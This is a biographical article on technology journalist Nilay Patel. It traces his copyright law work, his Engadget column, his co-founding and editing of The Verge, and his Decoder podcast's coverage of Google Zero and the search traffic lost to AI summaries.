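# Nilay Patel: from copyright lawyer to editor-in-chief of The Verge

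## Law school, legal practice and Engadget, 2003 to 2011

Nilay Patel is an American technology journalist and the editor-in-chief of The Verge, a technology news site he helped found in 2011. He also hosts Decoder, a podcast of interviews with executives and policymakers. He worked briefly as a copyright lawyer in Chicago before that, and he became known as a journalist for explaining the law to gadget buyers.

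### Education and legal practice

Patel earned a political science degree from the University of Chicago in 2003 and a law degree from the University of Wisconsin in 2006, according to *Nilay Patel*, a biographical page from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado. In an interview about lawyers in newsrooms with Poynter (2013), a journalism institute, he said he had settled on copyright as an undergraduate because of Napster, a service that let people copy songs from one another's computers until the record companies sued it. He remembered having a huge fight with his university over whether it could block Napster on campus.

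His first blogging job was at Gapers Block, a site about Chicago that published from April 2003 until January 2016. That span is too long to show when he worked there, but it was presumably before Engadget, where he was writing by the summer of 2007.

After law school he went to work for Saper Law Offices, a Chicago firm. He wrote terms of service at one point, but he spent a lot of his time advising college students to settle when the record industry accused them of sharing music files. In August 2007 he explained why to Engadget's readers in *Know Your Rights* (Patel, 2007). The Recording Industry Association of America, the trade body behind the lawsuits, could get at least $750 for each shared track, while a settlement usually cost between $3,000 and $5,000. Someone who had shared ten songs was therefore better off settling, even before counting legal fees.

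Patel told Poynter, "You don't get to win. You barely get to fight." He recalled warning students at DePaul University that they would have to drop out for a semester and work at a pizza joint. His writing at the time was a little less bleak, and mentioned a couple of successful defences among the many unhappy settlements.

Patel finished law school in 2006 and, according to Poynter, gave up the law when Engadget offered him a full-time job in 2008, so he practised for at most two and a half years, and perhaps closer to one. Engadget introduced him as an "ex-copyright attorney" above his *Know Your Rights* piece of 24 August 2007, but as a "copyright attorney" a week later and again in September. The "ex" may have been a joke or a slip, or he may have left Saper before he thought of himself as having quit the profession. The Poynter interview gives no dates for his time at the firm and mentions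 no other legal employer.

His reasons for leaving are clearer. The work was not the crusade he had imagined as a student, and Engadget offered him full-time pay for what he already did on the side. He still described the decision as agonising.

### The law column at Engadget

Patel got into Engadget, a gadget blog founded in 2004 and owned by AOL since 2005, by emailing the site to complain that its legal coverage was subpar. To improve it, he wrote Know Your Rights, a series in which a lawyer answers questions from an imaginary reader who heckles him. He began the series on 24 August 2007 with a topical question that week, whether it was illegal to unlock an iPhone so that it worked on a network other than AT&T's.

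His answer depended on the wording of an exemption to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The act forbids people to break the digital locks around copyrighted code, including the iPhone's firmware, but the Copyright Office had issued six exemptions the year before. One allowed consumers to unlock a phone "for the sole purpose of lawfully connecting to a wireless telephone communication network". Patel thought "sole purpose" probably excluded anyone who unlocked iPhones to sell them on eBay, because their purpose was profit. He added that the exemption removed liability only under the DMCA, so Apple or AT&T could still sue under other laws, and that it would lapse in November 2009, after three years. He concluded that someone could unlock a single phone for personal use but would probably lose the warranty.

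Specialists held similar views. Three days later, Fortt (2007), in *Should it be a crime to unlock an iPhone?*, relayed an InfoWorld report that lawyers disagreed about the legality of posting instructions or selling unlocking software, but that most saw no problem with unlocking one's own phone. EFF, the digital rights group, called the answer complicated and referred its readers to Jennifer Granick, the Stanford law professor who had won the exemption. *Unfair Sacrifice of User Interests if Unlocking iPhone is Illegal*, on a York University law school blog, cited Patel on how the DMCA and the exemption fitted together.

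A month into the series, Patel's *Know Your Rights* of 21 September 2007 explained this way of reading by arguing that law works a lot like code. The words "fair use" are a pointer to a section of the Copyright Act and the case law around it, so nobody can work out what they permit from the everyday meaning of "fair". He listed the four things courts weigh (the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market value) and added that each is a pointer to decades of decisions. He then advised readers to keep it simple and use their common sense, and had the heckler point out the contradiction.

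He also wrote longer analyses of corporate disputes. *Apple vs. Palm* (Patel, 2009) is about Apple's threats over the Palm Pre, a rival phone whose multitouch gestures closely resembled the iPhone's.

The column of 4 May 2010 concerned H.264, the video compression standard used by YouTube, Blu-ray discs and many new cameras. A few days earlier OSNews, a site about operating systems, had published an alarming article on the subject. Its writer had found that the manual for a $3,000 Canon camera included a licence for personal and non-commercial use only, and that more expensive professional models had the same restriction. The writer concluded that anyone who shot video for money owed royalties to MPEG-LA, which licensed the H.264 patents for the 26 companies and organisations that held them.

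In *Know Your Rights*, Patel (2010) explained that a patent covers making, using and selling the invention. MPEG-LA therefore offered two licences, one for companies that made H.264 encoders and decoders and one for companies that distributed H.264 video. Yearly royalties under each ranged from nothing to $5 million. MPEG-LA told Engadget that, generally, only the party that made the encoder and the party that delivered the finished video to viewers had to pay. By that account, a filmmaker with a camera, who came between the two, generally would not have to pay.

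Patel agreed that the fine print in the manuals was aggressive and broad, and that it seemed to conflict with MPEG-LA's stated position. Engadget therefore asked MPEG-LA directly, and it said that a person did not need a licence merely to shoot commercial video with an H.264 camera, and that a viewer would never need one.

MPEG-LA charged nothing for distributing free internet video and would not start charging before 2015. If it did start then, the video provider would pay, so Google would be charged for YouTube clips rather than the people who uploaded them. Patel told professionals who sold H.264 video directly to customers to talk to a real lawyer.

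Patel was less reassuring about the alternatives to H.264. Theora, a royalty-free rival, infringed patents held by MPEG-LA's members, according to the group's president, but no court had settled the point. A company could pay MPEG-LA and get some legal protection, or save the money and risk a lawsuit. Mozilla, which made the Firefox browser, would have had to pay about $5 million a year for H.264 and also objected to it on principle. Patel said he could respect that, though he thought H.264 had already won.

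The column's weakness is that it relied on what MPEG-LA told a journalist, which was not part of the contract, and the contract still read "non-commercial". The OSNews writer made a similar objection in an update and also complained that the quotations from MPEG-LA were anonymous, but accepted them after an Engadget editor replied that the statements were deliberately on behalf of the whole organisation. Patel himself wanted MPEG-LA to clarify its terms and camera makers to print bigger notices. Within months, in August 2010, MPEG-LA settled one question he had left open by making free internet video permanently royalty-free, in an announcement listed on the wiki of the campaign End Software Patents. The column also reached Linux developers, who had more reason than most to distrust the format, through LWN's *H.264, patent licensing, and you (Engadget)* (2010).

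SAY Media named Patel one of ten "voices that matter" in technology journalism, and Silicon Flatirons credits this kind of legal explanation for it.

### How long he was managing editor

Silicon Flatirons also says Patel was managing editor of Engadget for four years, which cannot be right. In Engadget's *Some news from the editor's desk* (2008), posted on 22 July, Ryan Block, then the site's editor, announced that he was stepping down and identified Joshua Fruhlinger as the current managing editor. Patel left in March 2011, so even if he had replaced Fruhlinger the next day, he would have held the job for less than two years and eight months.

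The other date given for his joining Engadget, 2008, fits his full-time job but not his writing. His column, Know Your Rights, began in August 2007, and the introduction to the first one already described him as Engadget's own attorney. From then until March 2011 is a little over three and a half years, which can reasonably be rounded up to four. The biography probably applies his final title to his whole time at the site. He became managing editor sometime between July 2008 and his departure, but the exact date is unclear.

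### Leaving AOL

Engadget's staff began to leave before Patel did. Early in 2011 an internal AOL document called "The AOL Way" leaked. The Next Web's *The AOL Way claims its first victim* (2011) described it as a plan to turn AOL into a content farm, publishing more articles to increase page views and therefore revenue. The victim was Paul Miller, an Engadget editor who resigned in February. Initial Charge's *Leaving AOL* (2011) quoted his complaint that AOL "sees content as a commodity it can sell ads against". His colleague Ross Miller also resigned. On 20 February, Gruber (2011) quoted him telling readers that the AOL Way was a catalyst but not his only reason.

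Patel was the next to leave, on 4 March. He explained his decision about a week later on his personal blog, which Neowin's *Engadget editors Topolsky, Patel exit; AOL Way not to blame [Update]* summarised. He had passed on a possible promotion to editor-in-chief, and he wrote that the next five years were "critically important". His explanation included no open complaint about AOL. His mention of the promotion suggests he knew the job was about to fall vacant, and on 12 March the editor-in-chief, Joshua Topolsky, announced his own exit. In Engadget's *Hello, I must be going* (2011), Topolsky was just as mild, citing challenges that did not fit his daily schedule.

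Unnamed sources spoke more frankly to Kara Swisher of All Things Digital, telling her that the departures had been a long time coming and stemmed from a range of problems with working for AOL. Talking Biz News' *Engadget editor, ME leave tech news site* (2011) quoted her report. The sources denied that AOL's $315 million purchase of the Huffington Post had caused the departures. Arianna Huffington, AOL's new head of content, had tried hard to keep Topolsky. VentureBeat's *Engadget's top editors say adios to AOL* reported that AOL laid off 900 people that same week and that Engadget had more than 14 million visitors a month.

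By April Topolsky was also franker. He told David Carr of The New York Times that Engadget ran on blogging technology from 2003 and had not hired anyone since he took charge, remarks that Adweek's *Topolsky, Engadget Team To SB Nation To Build Tech Site* repeated. He was joining a new technology site that SB Nation, a network of sports blogs, was going to back. SB Nation's chief executive, Jim Bankoff, had persuaded AOL to buy Engadget's parent when he was an executive there. The Mary Sue's *Now We Know Where All of Those Engadget Writers Are Going* printed Bankoff's list of the people joining him: Topolsky, Patel, Joanna Stern, Paul Miller, Ross Miller, Chris Ziegler, and the product developers Dan Chilton and Justin Glow. The plan makes Patel's remark about the next five years easier to understand, though he may well have shared his colleagues' grievances.

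Engadget filled the vacancies quickly. In *Welcome to Engadget*, published on 4 April, Stevens (2011) introduced himself as the new editor-in-chief and said that Darren Murph had already taken over as managing editor.

The SB Nation site would not be ready until the autumn, so the group published on a blog called This Is My Next, named after a phrase Topolsky used in reviews of devices he especially liked. He, Patel and Paul Miller had hosted the Engadget podcast together, and they continued it on the blog. By August 2011 the blog had reached 1 million unique visitors and 3.4 million page views. By October it was drawing 3 million visitors a month, about a fifth of Engadget's audience when they left, and 10 million page views. It closed on 1 November, when The Verge launched.

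## Founding The Verge and becoming its editor, 2011 to 2021

The Verge opened on 1 November 2011. The company behind SB Nation renamed itself Vox Media the same day because its chief executive, Jim Bankoff, planned to publish on subjects beyond sport. Topolsky was The Verge's editor-in-chief, and Patel, who had also left AOL that March, was its first managing editor.

### The launch

Topolsky chose SB Nation largely for its software. He said in Nieman Lab's *Topolsky and Bankoff on Engadget, SB Nation, and the new tech site* (2011) that at Engadget he sometimes had to plead with AOL's developers for changes to the site. SB Nation wrote its own publishing tools and kept changing them in response to readers. One of them, the story stream, linked each new article to earlier ones on the same subject, so a reader who was new to BlackBerry's troubles could catch up.

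The partnership still looked odd because most of SB Nation's 304 blogs were about sport, as Digital Trends' *Former Engadget team joins SB Nation* pointed out, but Bankoff said the two audiences overlapped, MediaPost reported. The Verge borrowed some of the sports sites' structure. Its 12 hubs each collected coverage of a company or product, such as Android, and Nieman Lab's *This is their next* (2011) compared them to SB Nation's separate team sites.

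*With The Verge, SB Nation looks beyond just gadgets* (Roberts, 2011) reports that twelve of Topolsky's former Engadget colleagues were working for him at the launch. The company's investors included Accel and Comcast Ventures, and BMW had bought advertising.

Vox Media claimed 4 million unique visitors and 20 million page views for The Verge at launch, presumably in its first month. The temporary blog, This Is My Next, had reached 3 million visitors a month. Sources disagree about its page views. Roberts gave 10 million as the total since the blog began, while Bankoff told Nieman Lab it was the monthly figure. One of the founders also gave it as a monthly figure in Washingtonian's *Technology News Site The Verge Launches in DC* (2011), and said the new site should do significantly better in its first month. If the monthly figure is right, the launch roughly doubled page views but increased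 visitors by only a third.

*The success of the Verge tech news site* (Roush, 2012) reported a lower outside count from a year later. The measurement firm comScore found 3.1 million American visitors to The Verge in October 2012, compared with 6.3 million for Engadget and 6.5 million for Gizmodo, another gadget blog. These figures leave out readers abroad, so they do not contradict the company's claim, but The Verge's American audience was only about half of Engadget's. Marty Moe, Vox Media's chief content officer, said the site was already "very profitable" and had sold all its advertising space for months.

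### Who founded it

Patel's biography at Silicon Flatirons calls him a co-founder. Other lists of the site's creators include only Topolsky, Bankoff and Moe, who had also been an executive at AOL.

The shorter list matches the coverage at the time. Roberts called Moe a co-founder and did not mention Patel, and the launch-day interview in *Former AOLers launches tech site The Verge* (Roush, 2011) was with the same three men. But by July 2014, Poynter (2014) called both Topolsky and Patel co-founders. Dieter Bohn, another of the site's editors, used "we" about its founding in his 2022 farewell, quoted in *Dieter Bohn bids farewell* (Wynne).

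People probably use "co-founder" in two senses, either for Topolsky, Bankoff and Moe, who were the public faces of the new company, or for the larger group of journalists who spent most of 2011 preparing the site. Patel belongs to the larger group, and it is fair to call him a co-founder of The Verge, though he did not found Vox Media.

### The Instagram terms of service

Patel continued to explain contracts at The Verge. His best-known attempt concerned the new terms of service that Instagram published on 17 December 2012, to take effect on 16 January. Facebook had bought the photo-sharing service earlier that year for $1 billion. Verdict's *Instagram’s Terms of Service Revision* (2012) quotes the sentence that caused most of the anger. Users would agree that a business could pay Instagram to display their photos, usernames and likenesses "in connection with paid or sponsored content or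 promotions", without any payment to them.

Many reports said that Instagram was going to sell people's photos. Declan McCullagh of CNET wrote that it could become the world's largest stock photo agency. He gave the example of a hotel in Hawaii that pays Facebook for photos guests took there and uses them in its brochures and television advertisements. Scientific American's *Instagram Says It Now Has the Right to Sell Your Photos* reprinted the example.

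Patel thought this was wrong, and that the new clause was narrower than the old one. His argument depended on the word "display". Copyright is a bundle of separate rights, so permission to display a photo does not include permission to alter it or make something new from it. ETCentric's *Instagram Users and Privacy Advocates Riled by New Terms of Service* (2012) repeated his example, in which Budweiser could pay for a box in the timeline showing users' favourite photos of a bar, but could not modify those photos or combine them with other material. Facebook already sold something similar, Sponsored Posts, which let a film's makers pay to make a user's post about the film more prominent in friends' feeds.

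The old terms were much looser. They let Instagram "modify" and "add to" photos, and place advertising "on, about, or in conjunction with" them. The Week's *The kerfuffle over Instagram's new user terms* quoted Patel's conclusion that people could have had the same freakout on the day Instagram launched.

Patel was more convincing about the advertising clause than about the terms as a whole. McCullagh had also relied on a different section, in which Instagram dropped the word "limited" from its licence and added "transferable" and "sub-licensable". The meaning of "display" does not determine what another company could do with a licence passed on by Instagram. Plagiarism Today's *The Real Fail Behind Instagram’s TOS* still said Patel was most likely right that Instagram could not sell photos in the way people feared.

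Two other objections had little to do with copyright. Kurt Opsahl, a lawyer at EFF, said that users could hardly give informed consent to commercial uses that Instagram had not specified. Verdict pointed out that someone who had never joined Instagram could end up in an advertisement because a friend had posted a picture of them. A license from the photographer doesn't establish that the person in the picture consented.

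Instagram backed down on 20 December, when its co-founder Kevin Systrom announced in *Updated Terms of Service Based on Your Feedback* that the advertising section would return to its October 2010 wording. He apologised for failing to communicate clearly and said the company had never intended to sell photos.

The next day Patel (2012), in *Why the Instagram debacle just taught every tech company to be shadier*, called this a loss for users. The public outcry had removed a clause about displaying photos in connection with advertising, but the clause that replaced it allowed advertising on the photos themselves. The Verge had already made the same point in its news report, *Instagram reverts terms of service after public outcry, makes them arguably worse* (2012).

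Patel was more worried about what other companies would learn from the reaction. Instagram had begun as Burbn, a rival to the check-in service Foursquare, and its original terms were broad enough to cover musical works and applications that users might upload. Once it knew what kind of company it was, it gave up the rights it didn't need and wrote the new terms in plainer language. People were furious when they read them. Patel expected lawyers to conclude that they should keep contracts vague and change them as seldom as possible, or make them so friendly that nobody would read them correctly.

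Systrom's retreat also restored only the advertising section, which many users may not have realised. Later Instagram terms quoted by the ABA Journal still contained a "transferable, sub-licensable" licence. Users lost the tighter advertising clause and kept the wording that had alarmed McCullagh, which somewhat strengthens Patel's case for calling it a loss. But Systrom also promised to finish planning any advertising products and explain them to users before introducing them. Patel gave that promise no weight. The promise was not part of the contract, but Instagram would have found it awkward to break after backing down so publicly.

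*Clicking Your Rights Away* (2013), a law journal article, reported a class action against Instagram for breach of contract and asked whether the policy had really changed. Plagiarism Today disagreed with one point in Patel's first article, that the fear came mostly from distrust of Facebook. It blamed terms of service in general, which companies can change at will and hardly anyone reads or understands. Patel's second article took nearly the same view.

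### Lawyers in newsrooms

In a January 2013 interview with Patel, Poynter argued that news organisations would benefit from having a copyright lawyer on staff, using the Instagram affair as its main example. Patel said that technology bloggers learn to "horsepower their way through a story", but that this doesn't work when the story is about a contract. Lawyers write for one another in a code that looks like English, so a reporter can misread a sentence that seems simple. In his own reporting, Patel tried to translate that code into language ordinary people could follow, which he called "Law School 101".

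He also thought that reporters misunderstood how disputes usually end. When Apple challenged New York City over a green apple symbol, The New York Times said the company was in a litigious mood. Patel saw an ordinary process in which two large organisations would eventually reach an agreement, and he complained that the press never reported the agreements. He worried that constant stories about a hopeless legal system would discourage readers from starting companies. He had been less cheerful about the law as a young lawyer, when he told students to settle.

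Poynter's case is partly persuasive, because a lawyer on the staff would have stopped some of the worst headlines about Instagram. But Opsahl, also a lawyer, found the terms troubling, so legal training would not have led every newsroom to the same story. Patel was proudest of The Verge's coverage of the patent trial between Apple and Samsung, because it involved no criticism of other journalists. He found it funny that so many law graduates were out of work and "none of them is competing with me".

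### Vox.com and the editorship

Patel left The Verge in March 2014 to be acting managing editor for the launch of Vox.com, Ezra Klein's general news site, which Vox Media also owned. The job was temporary from the start. Poynter, citing Kara Swisher, reported that Patel would later work on the company's property and restaurant sites, which it had acquired with the Curbed Network in November 2013.

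Topolsky's departure changed that plan. On 24 July 2014 The New York Times reported that he was joining Bloomberg to run a group of new online publications. Talking Biz News, quoting the report, gave his starting date as 4 August. Patel, who had been away from The Verge for about four months, announced the same day as the Times report that he would be its next editor-in-chief, with Bohn as executive editor.

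In his post *Welcome to the future*, Patel described broad plans for the site, writing, "Every story is a technology story; every technology story is a culture story." He praised the work that Klein and Melissa Bell had done at Vox.com with Chorus, the publishing software that Vox Media's sites shared, and wanted to bring some of it back with him. He said he still held Topolsky's original vision for the site, and wrote very little about what he would do differently from Topolsky.

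He was more specific that November, when he made Casey Newton the site's Silicon Valley editor. In Poynter's *Verge appoints Silicon Valley editor*, he said he did not want to cover the Valley like a trade publication such as Re/code or TechCrunch. He compared the difference to that between Variety and Vanity Fair. Six months later, Vox Media bought Re/code, by then spelled Recode (Fortune, 2015), and Recode's co-founder Walt Mossberg joined The Verge's editorial team.

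Patel oversaw a redesign for the site's fifth anniversary in November 2016. Many readers were now seeing The Verge's work on other companies' platforms, so the new design included matching graphics and animations for Facebook and YouTube, according to Nieman Lab.

Two months earlier, The Verge had dismissed its deputy editor, Chris Ziegler, one of the colleagues who came with Patel from Engadget, after learning that Ziegler had been working for Apple since July. He had continued to work on Verge stories that month, then stopped answering messages in August. Because The Verge covered Apple closely, his working for both was a clear conflict of interest.

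### The copyright strikes of 2019

In September 2018 The Verge published a guide to building a PC, with a video in which Stefan Etienne assembled a $2,000 gaming machine. Viewers who built computers found mistakes in almost every step. For example, he used far too much thermal paste, the compound that helps carry heat away from a processor. Some of the reaction became a campaign of online harassment against Etienne.

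In February 2019 Vox Media's lawyers sent YouTube a takedown notice under the DMCA, the copyright law that Patel had explained to iPhone owners in 2007. The law lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove material without first going to court. YouTube took down two videos criticising the guide, from the channels BitWit and ReviewTechUSA, and gave each channel a copyright strike. YouTube can remove a channel that has three strikes.

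Patel asked for the strikes to be withdrawn, and YouTube withdrew them and restored both videos. But he said he agreed with the lawyers' argument that the videos infringed copyright. Timothy B. Lee of Ars Technica disagreed, writing that although the law on this kind of video was unclear, the one precedent put it "solidly within the bounds" of fair use. In that case, a federal judge in New York ruled in 2017 that the YouTubers Ethan and Hila Klein could use clips from another man's video to mock it. Lee also thought the takedown was a good example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something makes many more people look at it.

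Lee probably had the stronger argument. Patel had told Engadget's readers that courts weigh four factors, and one of them, the purpose of the use, favoured the YouTubers because they were criticising the guide. Vox Media's strongest argument would have been about how much of the original they showed. Patel's position was at least coherent, since a copyright owner can have a valid claim and still be foolish to enforce it. But a publication that reviews other people's work benefits from a generous reading of fair use.

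Etienne gave his account nearly three years after the guide, in a video with the YouTuber Linus Sebastian. He said that he had built only four computers before the one in the guide, none of them on camera, and that The Verge had been unwilling to hear his concerns about the editing and had insisted on publishing. If that is right, Patel's newsroom was partly at fault.

### The rule on background briefings

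In November 2021 Patel announced a stricter policy on information that companies offer "on background", meaning that a journalist can use it but cannot name the person who supplied it. The arrangement can protect someone who would get into trouble for talking. Patel complained that technology companies' press officers were demanding it for routine statements, which left nobody accountable if a statement was misleading.

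Under the new policy, anything a press officer or other official representative told The Verge was on the record by default. The site could still agree to background terms, but only for a specific reason it could explain to readers.

Patel's own 2010 column on H.264 video, which included anonymous statements from MPEG-LA, might have conflicted with this rule. The policy applied only to The Verge, so a company that disliked it could brief a competitor instead.

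### The Vergecast

The Vergecast began on 4 November 2011, three days after the site opened. It followed the podcast that Patel had co-hosted at Engadget, and listeners could watch the hosts on a video stream. It won a People's Voice award, decided by public vote, at the 2013 Webby Awards for internet work.

The Vergecast was originally weekly. It went to two episodes a week in early 2024, which helped make room for both general technology news and gadgets. In October 2025, The Verge gave its subscribers an ad-free feed of the show. The Vergecast began publishing every weekday on 1 June 2026, starting with an episode about the video-maker Casey Neistat's advice on posting every day. The show received a Webby nomination that year.

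Patel's current role on the show is a little unclear. An undated page from The Verge names him as a host alongside David Pierce and Alex Cranz, but listings for the daily show name only Pierce. The short biography with Patel's Verge articles still describes him as co-host. He most likely appears regularly while Pierce hosts the daily episodes, which would make sense given that Patel is also editor-in-chief and has his own interview podcast, Decoder.

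## Decoder, Google Zero and the sale of The Verge, 2020 to 2026

Patel's interview podcast, Decoder, started with the audience of Recode Decode, a podcast that Kara Swisher, the journalist who co-founded Recode, had ended. The Verge, then part of the same company as Recode, released Decoder on its existing feed. Recode Decode dates from 2015, which is presumably why some podcast lists give that year for Decoder. The Verge's hosting page for the show, *Decoder with Nilay Patel*, still has the old name in its web address.

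### The interviews

Patel published a trailer and a short announcement, *Introducing Decoder, a new podcast about big ideas and other problems*, on 27 October 2020, and the first episode followed on 10 November. He had already been interviewing executives on The Vergecast, and he wanted the new show to focus more on how people build companies. His premise was that nothing about technology, business or policy is inevitable, because people chose how to build every app and how to write every law that governs it. He also thought a company selling toothbrushes now had much the same problems as a technology company, because both depended on the big technology companies.

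In the interviews, Patel regularly asks executives how their company is organised and how they make decisions. These questions follow from his premise that somebody chose the way a product works, so it helps to know who had the authority to choose and what they considered.

Decoder added a second weekly episode in February 2024. By November 2026, it was appearing on Mondays and Thursdays, with extra episodes on three Saturdays, according to its show notes (The Verge, 2026). Guests that month included the governor of New Jersey, the chief executive of the dating app Grindr, who answered listeners' questions, and a Harvard economist who studies supply chains. Some episodes have no executive, such as one in which Patel and a Verge reporter discussed whether the corporate structure of Anthropic, an AI company, could protect its safety work now that it had public shareholders.

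Another guest was Mitch Glazier of the Recording Industry Association of America, who had been a young lawyer there during the Napster lawsuits that drew Patel into copyright law. Patel enjoyed the conversation more than he had expected.

The show has also led to a book, Patel's *How to Get What You Want*, a guide to being more effective in work and life. St. Martin's is due to publish it on 27 May 2027. The YouTuber Hank Green guest-hosted the show in November 2026 to interview Patel about the book. Green had also interviewed him as guest host before, in *Hank Green makes Nilay Patel explain why websites have a future*.

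### Google Zero

Google Zero had become one of Decoder's main subjects. It is Patel's name for the point at which Google search stops sending readers to other websites. He had been using the phrase since about 2023, mostly to test guests who ran media companies by asking what would happen to their business if Google sent them no visitors.

Websites have long let Google copy and index their pages in return for links, and they earn money by showing advertisements to the people who click. If Google answers a question on its own page, fewer people need to click, and the site loses visits and advertising income. Suppose a site gets half its visits from Google and a third of those disappear. It loses a sixth of its visits and roughly a sixth of any advertising income that depends on page views, while its writers cost as much as before.

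Patel also worried that sites earning less would have less reason to publish new material, which Google's answers depend on. He expected people to flood the web with AI-generated pages to attract the remaining traffic.

He put this to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, in an interview published on 20 May 2024. They had recorded it the previous week, the day after Google announced that everyone in the United States would get AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries at the top of the search results. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search* (2024) is The Verge's transcript of the interview.

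Patel told Pichai that the idea was "born of my own paranoia". He said every source of readers The Verge had ever had grew and then shrank, and Google was the last large one for almost every website. He said Google Zero had already arrived for some small sites, naming HouseFresh, which reviews air purifiers, and Retro Dodo, which covers old video games. Both said their Google traffic had gone to zero and their businesses were doomed.

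Pichai declined to discuss particular sites and doubted that they showed a general trend. He gave the analogy of a restaurant owner who loses customers and concludes that people have stopped eating, when another restaurant may have opened next door. He said that Google had sent more traffic to the web over the past decade and that people had made similar predictions when readers moved from desktop computers to phones. He also said a link inside an AI Overview got more clicks than it would have got outside one.

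The two examples were weaker evidence about AI than Patel suggested. Both sites had lost their visitors before AI Overviews reached the general public, so something else, such as a change in how Google ranked pages, had probably caused most of the damage. But they showed how completely a small site can depend on Google's decisions, which was Patel's original worry.

Patel had a better argument when he asked for evidence. No public data supported the claim about clicks, and Google's tool for website owners did not separate clicks on AI Overviews from clicks on ordinary links. When Patel asked whether Google would separate them, Pichai called it a good question for the search team and said that the more detail Google published, the more people would design pages to suit it. Such manipulation is a real problem for a search engine, but it is hard to see how a count of clicks would help anyone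 do it.

Patel then handed Pichai his own phone, which showed a screenshot of an AI Overview about a JetBlue airport lounge next to the web page Google had drawn on. The wording was nearly identical. Pichai sighed and said that Google handles billions of queries, so anyone can find a bad one. He said that most summaries added something and that people who disliked them would let Google know.

Patel and Pichai discussed reports that OpenAI had trained its video generator, Sora, on videos from YouTube, which Google owns. Pichai said he expected companies to follow YouTube's terms and conditions. Patel replied that most people who put work on the web have no licensing team to enforce their terms, and asked whether Pichai could see why they felt the same way about Google. "Absolutely," Pichai said, but he promised them nothing specific. When fair use came up, he said, "I'm not going to argue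 that with you given your background."

Patel returned to the subject ten days later in a half-hour episode, *Google Zero is here. Now what?*, which extended the discussion to any business that builds on a platform it does not control. He interviewed Pichai again in May 2025. PPC Land reported that this time Pichai argued the web was growing, because the number of pages available to Google's crawler had risen by 45% in two years. That does not answer Patel, because a page count does not measure how many people visit the pages, and some of the growth may have been the AI-generated spam he had complained about.

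### What happened to the clicks

Independent evidence came that summer from Pew Research Center (2025), which analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. The participants made 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, according to PPC Land, and 58% of the participants saw at least one AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one, a finding that Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quoted from Pew's researchers.

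The study is more reliable than a survey because it recorded what people did instead of asking them to remember it. But Google chose which searches got a summary, rather than Pew assigning them at random. Google may have chosen questions with short factual answers, and people would have clicked less on those anyway. The gap between 15% and 8% is therefore probably larger than the effect of the summaries alone.

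Google replied that AI summaries create new opportunities for people to connect with websites (Muscat, 2025, *STUDY*). The 1% figure makes that hard to believe, at least for the sites a summary cites. The figure doesn't strictly contradict what Pichai had told Patel, because Pichai was comparing the same link in two positions, while Pew was counting all the links together. Google could have settled the matter by publishing the numbers Patel had asked for.

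In August 2025 Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported that search was holding steady as a source of traffic to major news publishers, which seemed to favour Google. The data came from Chartbeat, a company that measures visits to publishers' websites. Five months later the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* summarised a report from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, which used Chartbeat data and found that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites had fallen by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025.

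The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The August one was about search's share of all traffic, which can stay the same while total traffic shrinks. It also covered large publishers, which have lost the least. In March, Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reported newer Chartbeat data showing that search visits had fallen over two years by 22% for large publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 60% for small ones, those with between 1,000 and 10,000 page views a day. Patel was right when he told Pichai that small sites were getting hurt the most.

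It is less clear how much of the fall is due to AI. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) gave a second figure from the same report, a fall of only 21% since May 2023. If both figures cover the same sites, traffic must have risen by about 18% before it fell, and it was above its 2023 level six months after AI Overviews launched in the United States. Pichai's optimism in May 2024 was therefore more reasonable than it looks now. Nic Newman, who wrote the report, said it was "not clear how much of this is down to AI overviews", and that Google had mostly kept them away from hard news. But *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*, which quoted him, also noted that much of the decline outside the United States coincided with the arrival of AI Overviews in those markets.

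Google Zero works better as a question for executives than as a forecast, because none of these figures shows average search traffic at zero. The 280 media leaders the Reuters Institute surveyed expected to lose another 43% of their search traffic over three years. That would be terrible for many of them, but it would leave them with more than half of their current search traffic.

### The home page and subscriptions

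Patel's answer was to give people reasons to come to The Verge directly. In 2022 the site redesigned its home page to look like a social media feed, including very short items called Quick Posts. He later said the idea was that "we should be able to tweet to our homepage". A reporter who spotted something interesting could post it on the site instead of on Twitter.

Newsletters served the same purpose. In July 2025, Willison quoted Patel as calling them another kind of direct traffic and saying, "I don't intend to ever rely on someone else's distribution ever again".

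The Verge began selling subscriptions in December 2024, at $7 a month or $50 a year. Patel and the site's publisher, Helen Havlak, explained the decision on a Vergecast episode that The Verge (2026) released on 21 April. Havlak said the old economics of the web were dead. Google and, at times, Facebook had once sent so many visitors that a site could support itself with advertisements that each paid very little. With that traffic shrinking, she wanted subscriptions to cover most of the site's daily running costs and advertising to help it grow.

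Patel put it more gloomily. He said he had been paranoid the whole time that everything would go away, so he wanted many sources of income and as direct a relationship with readers as possible. He remembered mornings when Facebook sent 5 million visitors, or Google sent a flood of them, and said all of that traffic was gone. He gave no figures for what remained, so it is hard to tell how literally to take this.

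His model was Spotify, which gets most of its paying customers from its free version. The free part of The Verge would be useful every day, and eventually a reader would come across a story worth paying for. He also wanted subscribers to feel part of a community, and thought many competitors were "selling you links".

After sixteen months, Havlak said subscriptions were growing at a healthy rate and had become a significant source of revenue. Neither of them gave a number of subscribers. Advertising still brought in most of the money, and Havlak didn't expect subscriptions to overtake it for some time. The Verge was better placed than most sites to survive a fall in traffic, because it sold much of its advertising directly to companies that wanted to reach its particular audience.

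Patel's rule against reading advertisements on his podcasts made it harder to sell advertising, because advertisers increasingly want hosts to endorse their products. He said his refusal "drives the business side of our company crazy". The Verge tried other formats instead. In one, called Hype Desk, former journalists who now work on the commercial side try out a sponsor's product. In another, advertisers buy a post in the home page feed. In a test, these posts got about 17 times as much engagement as a banner.

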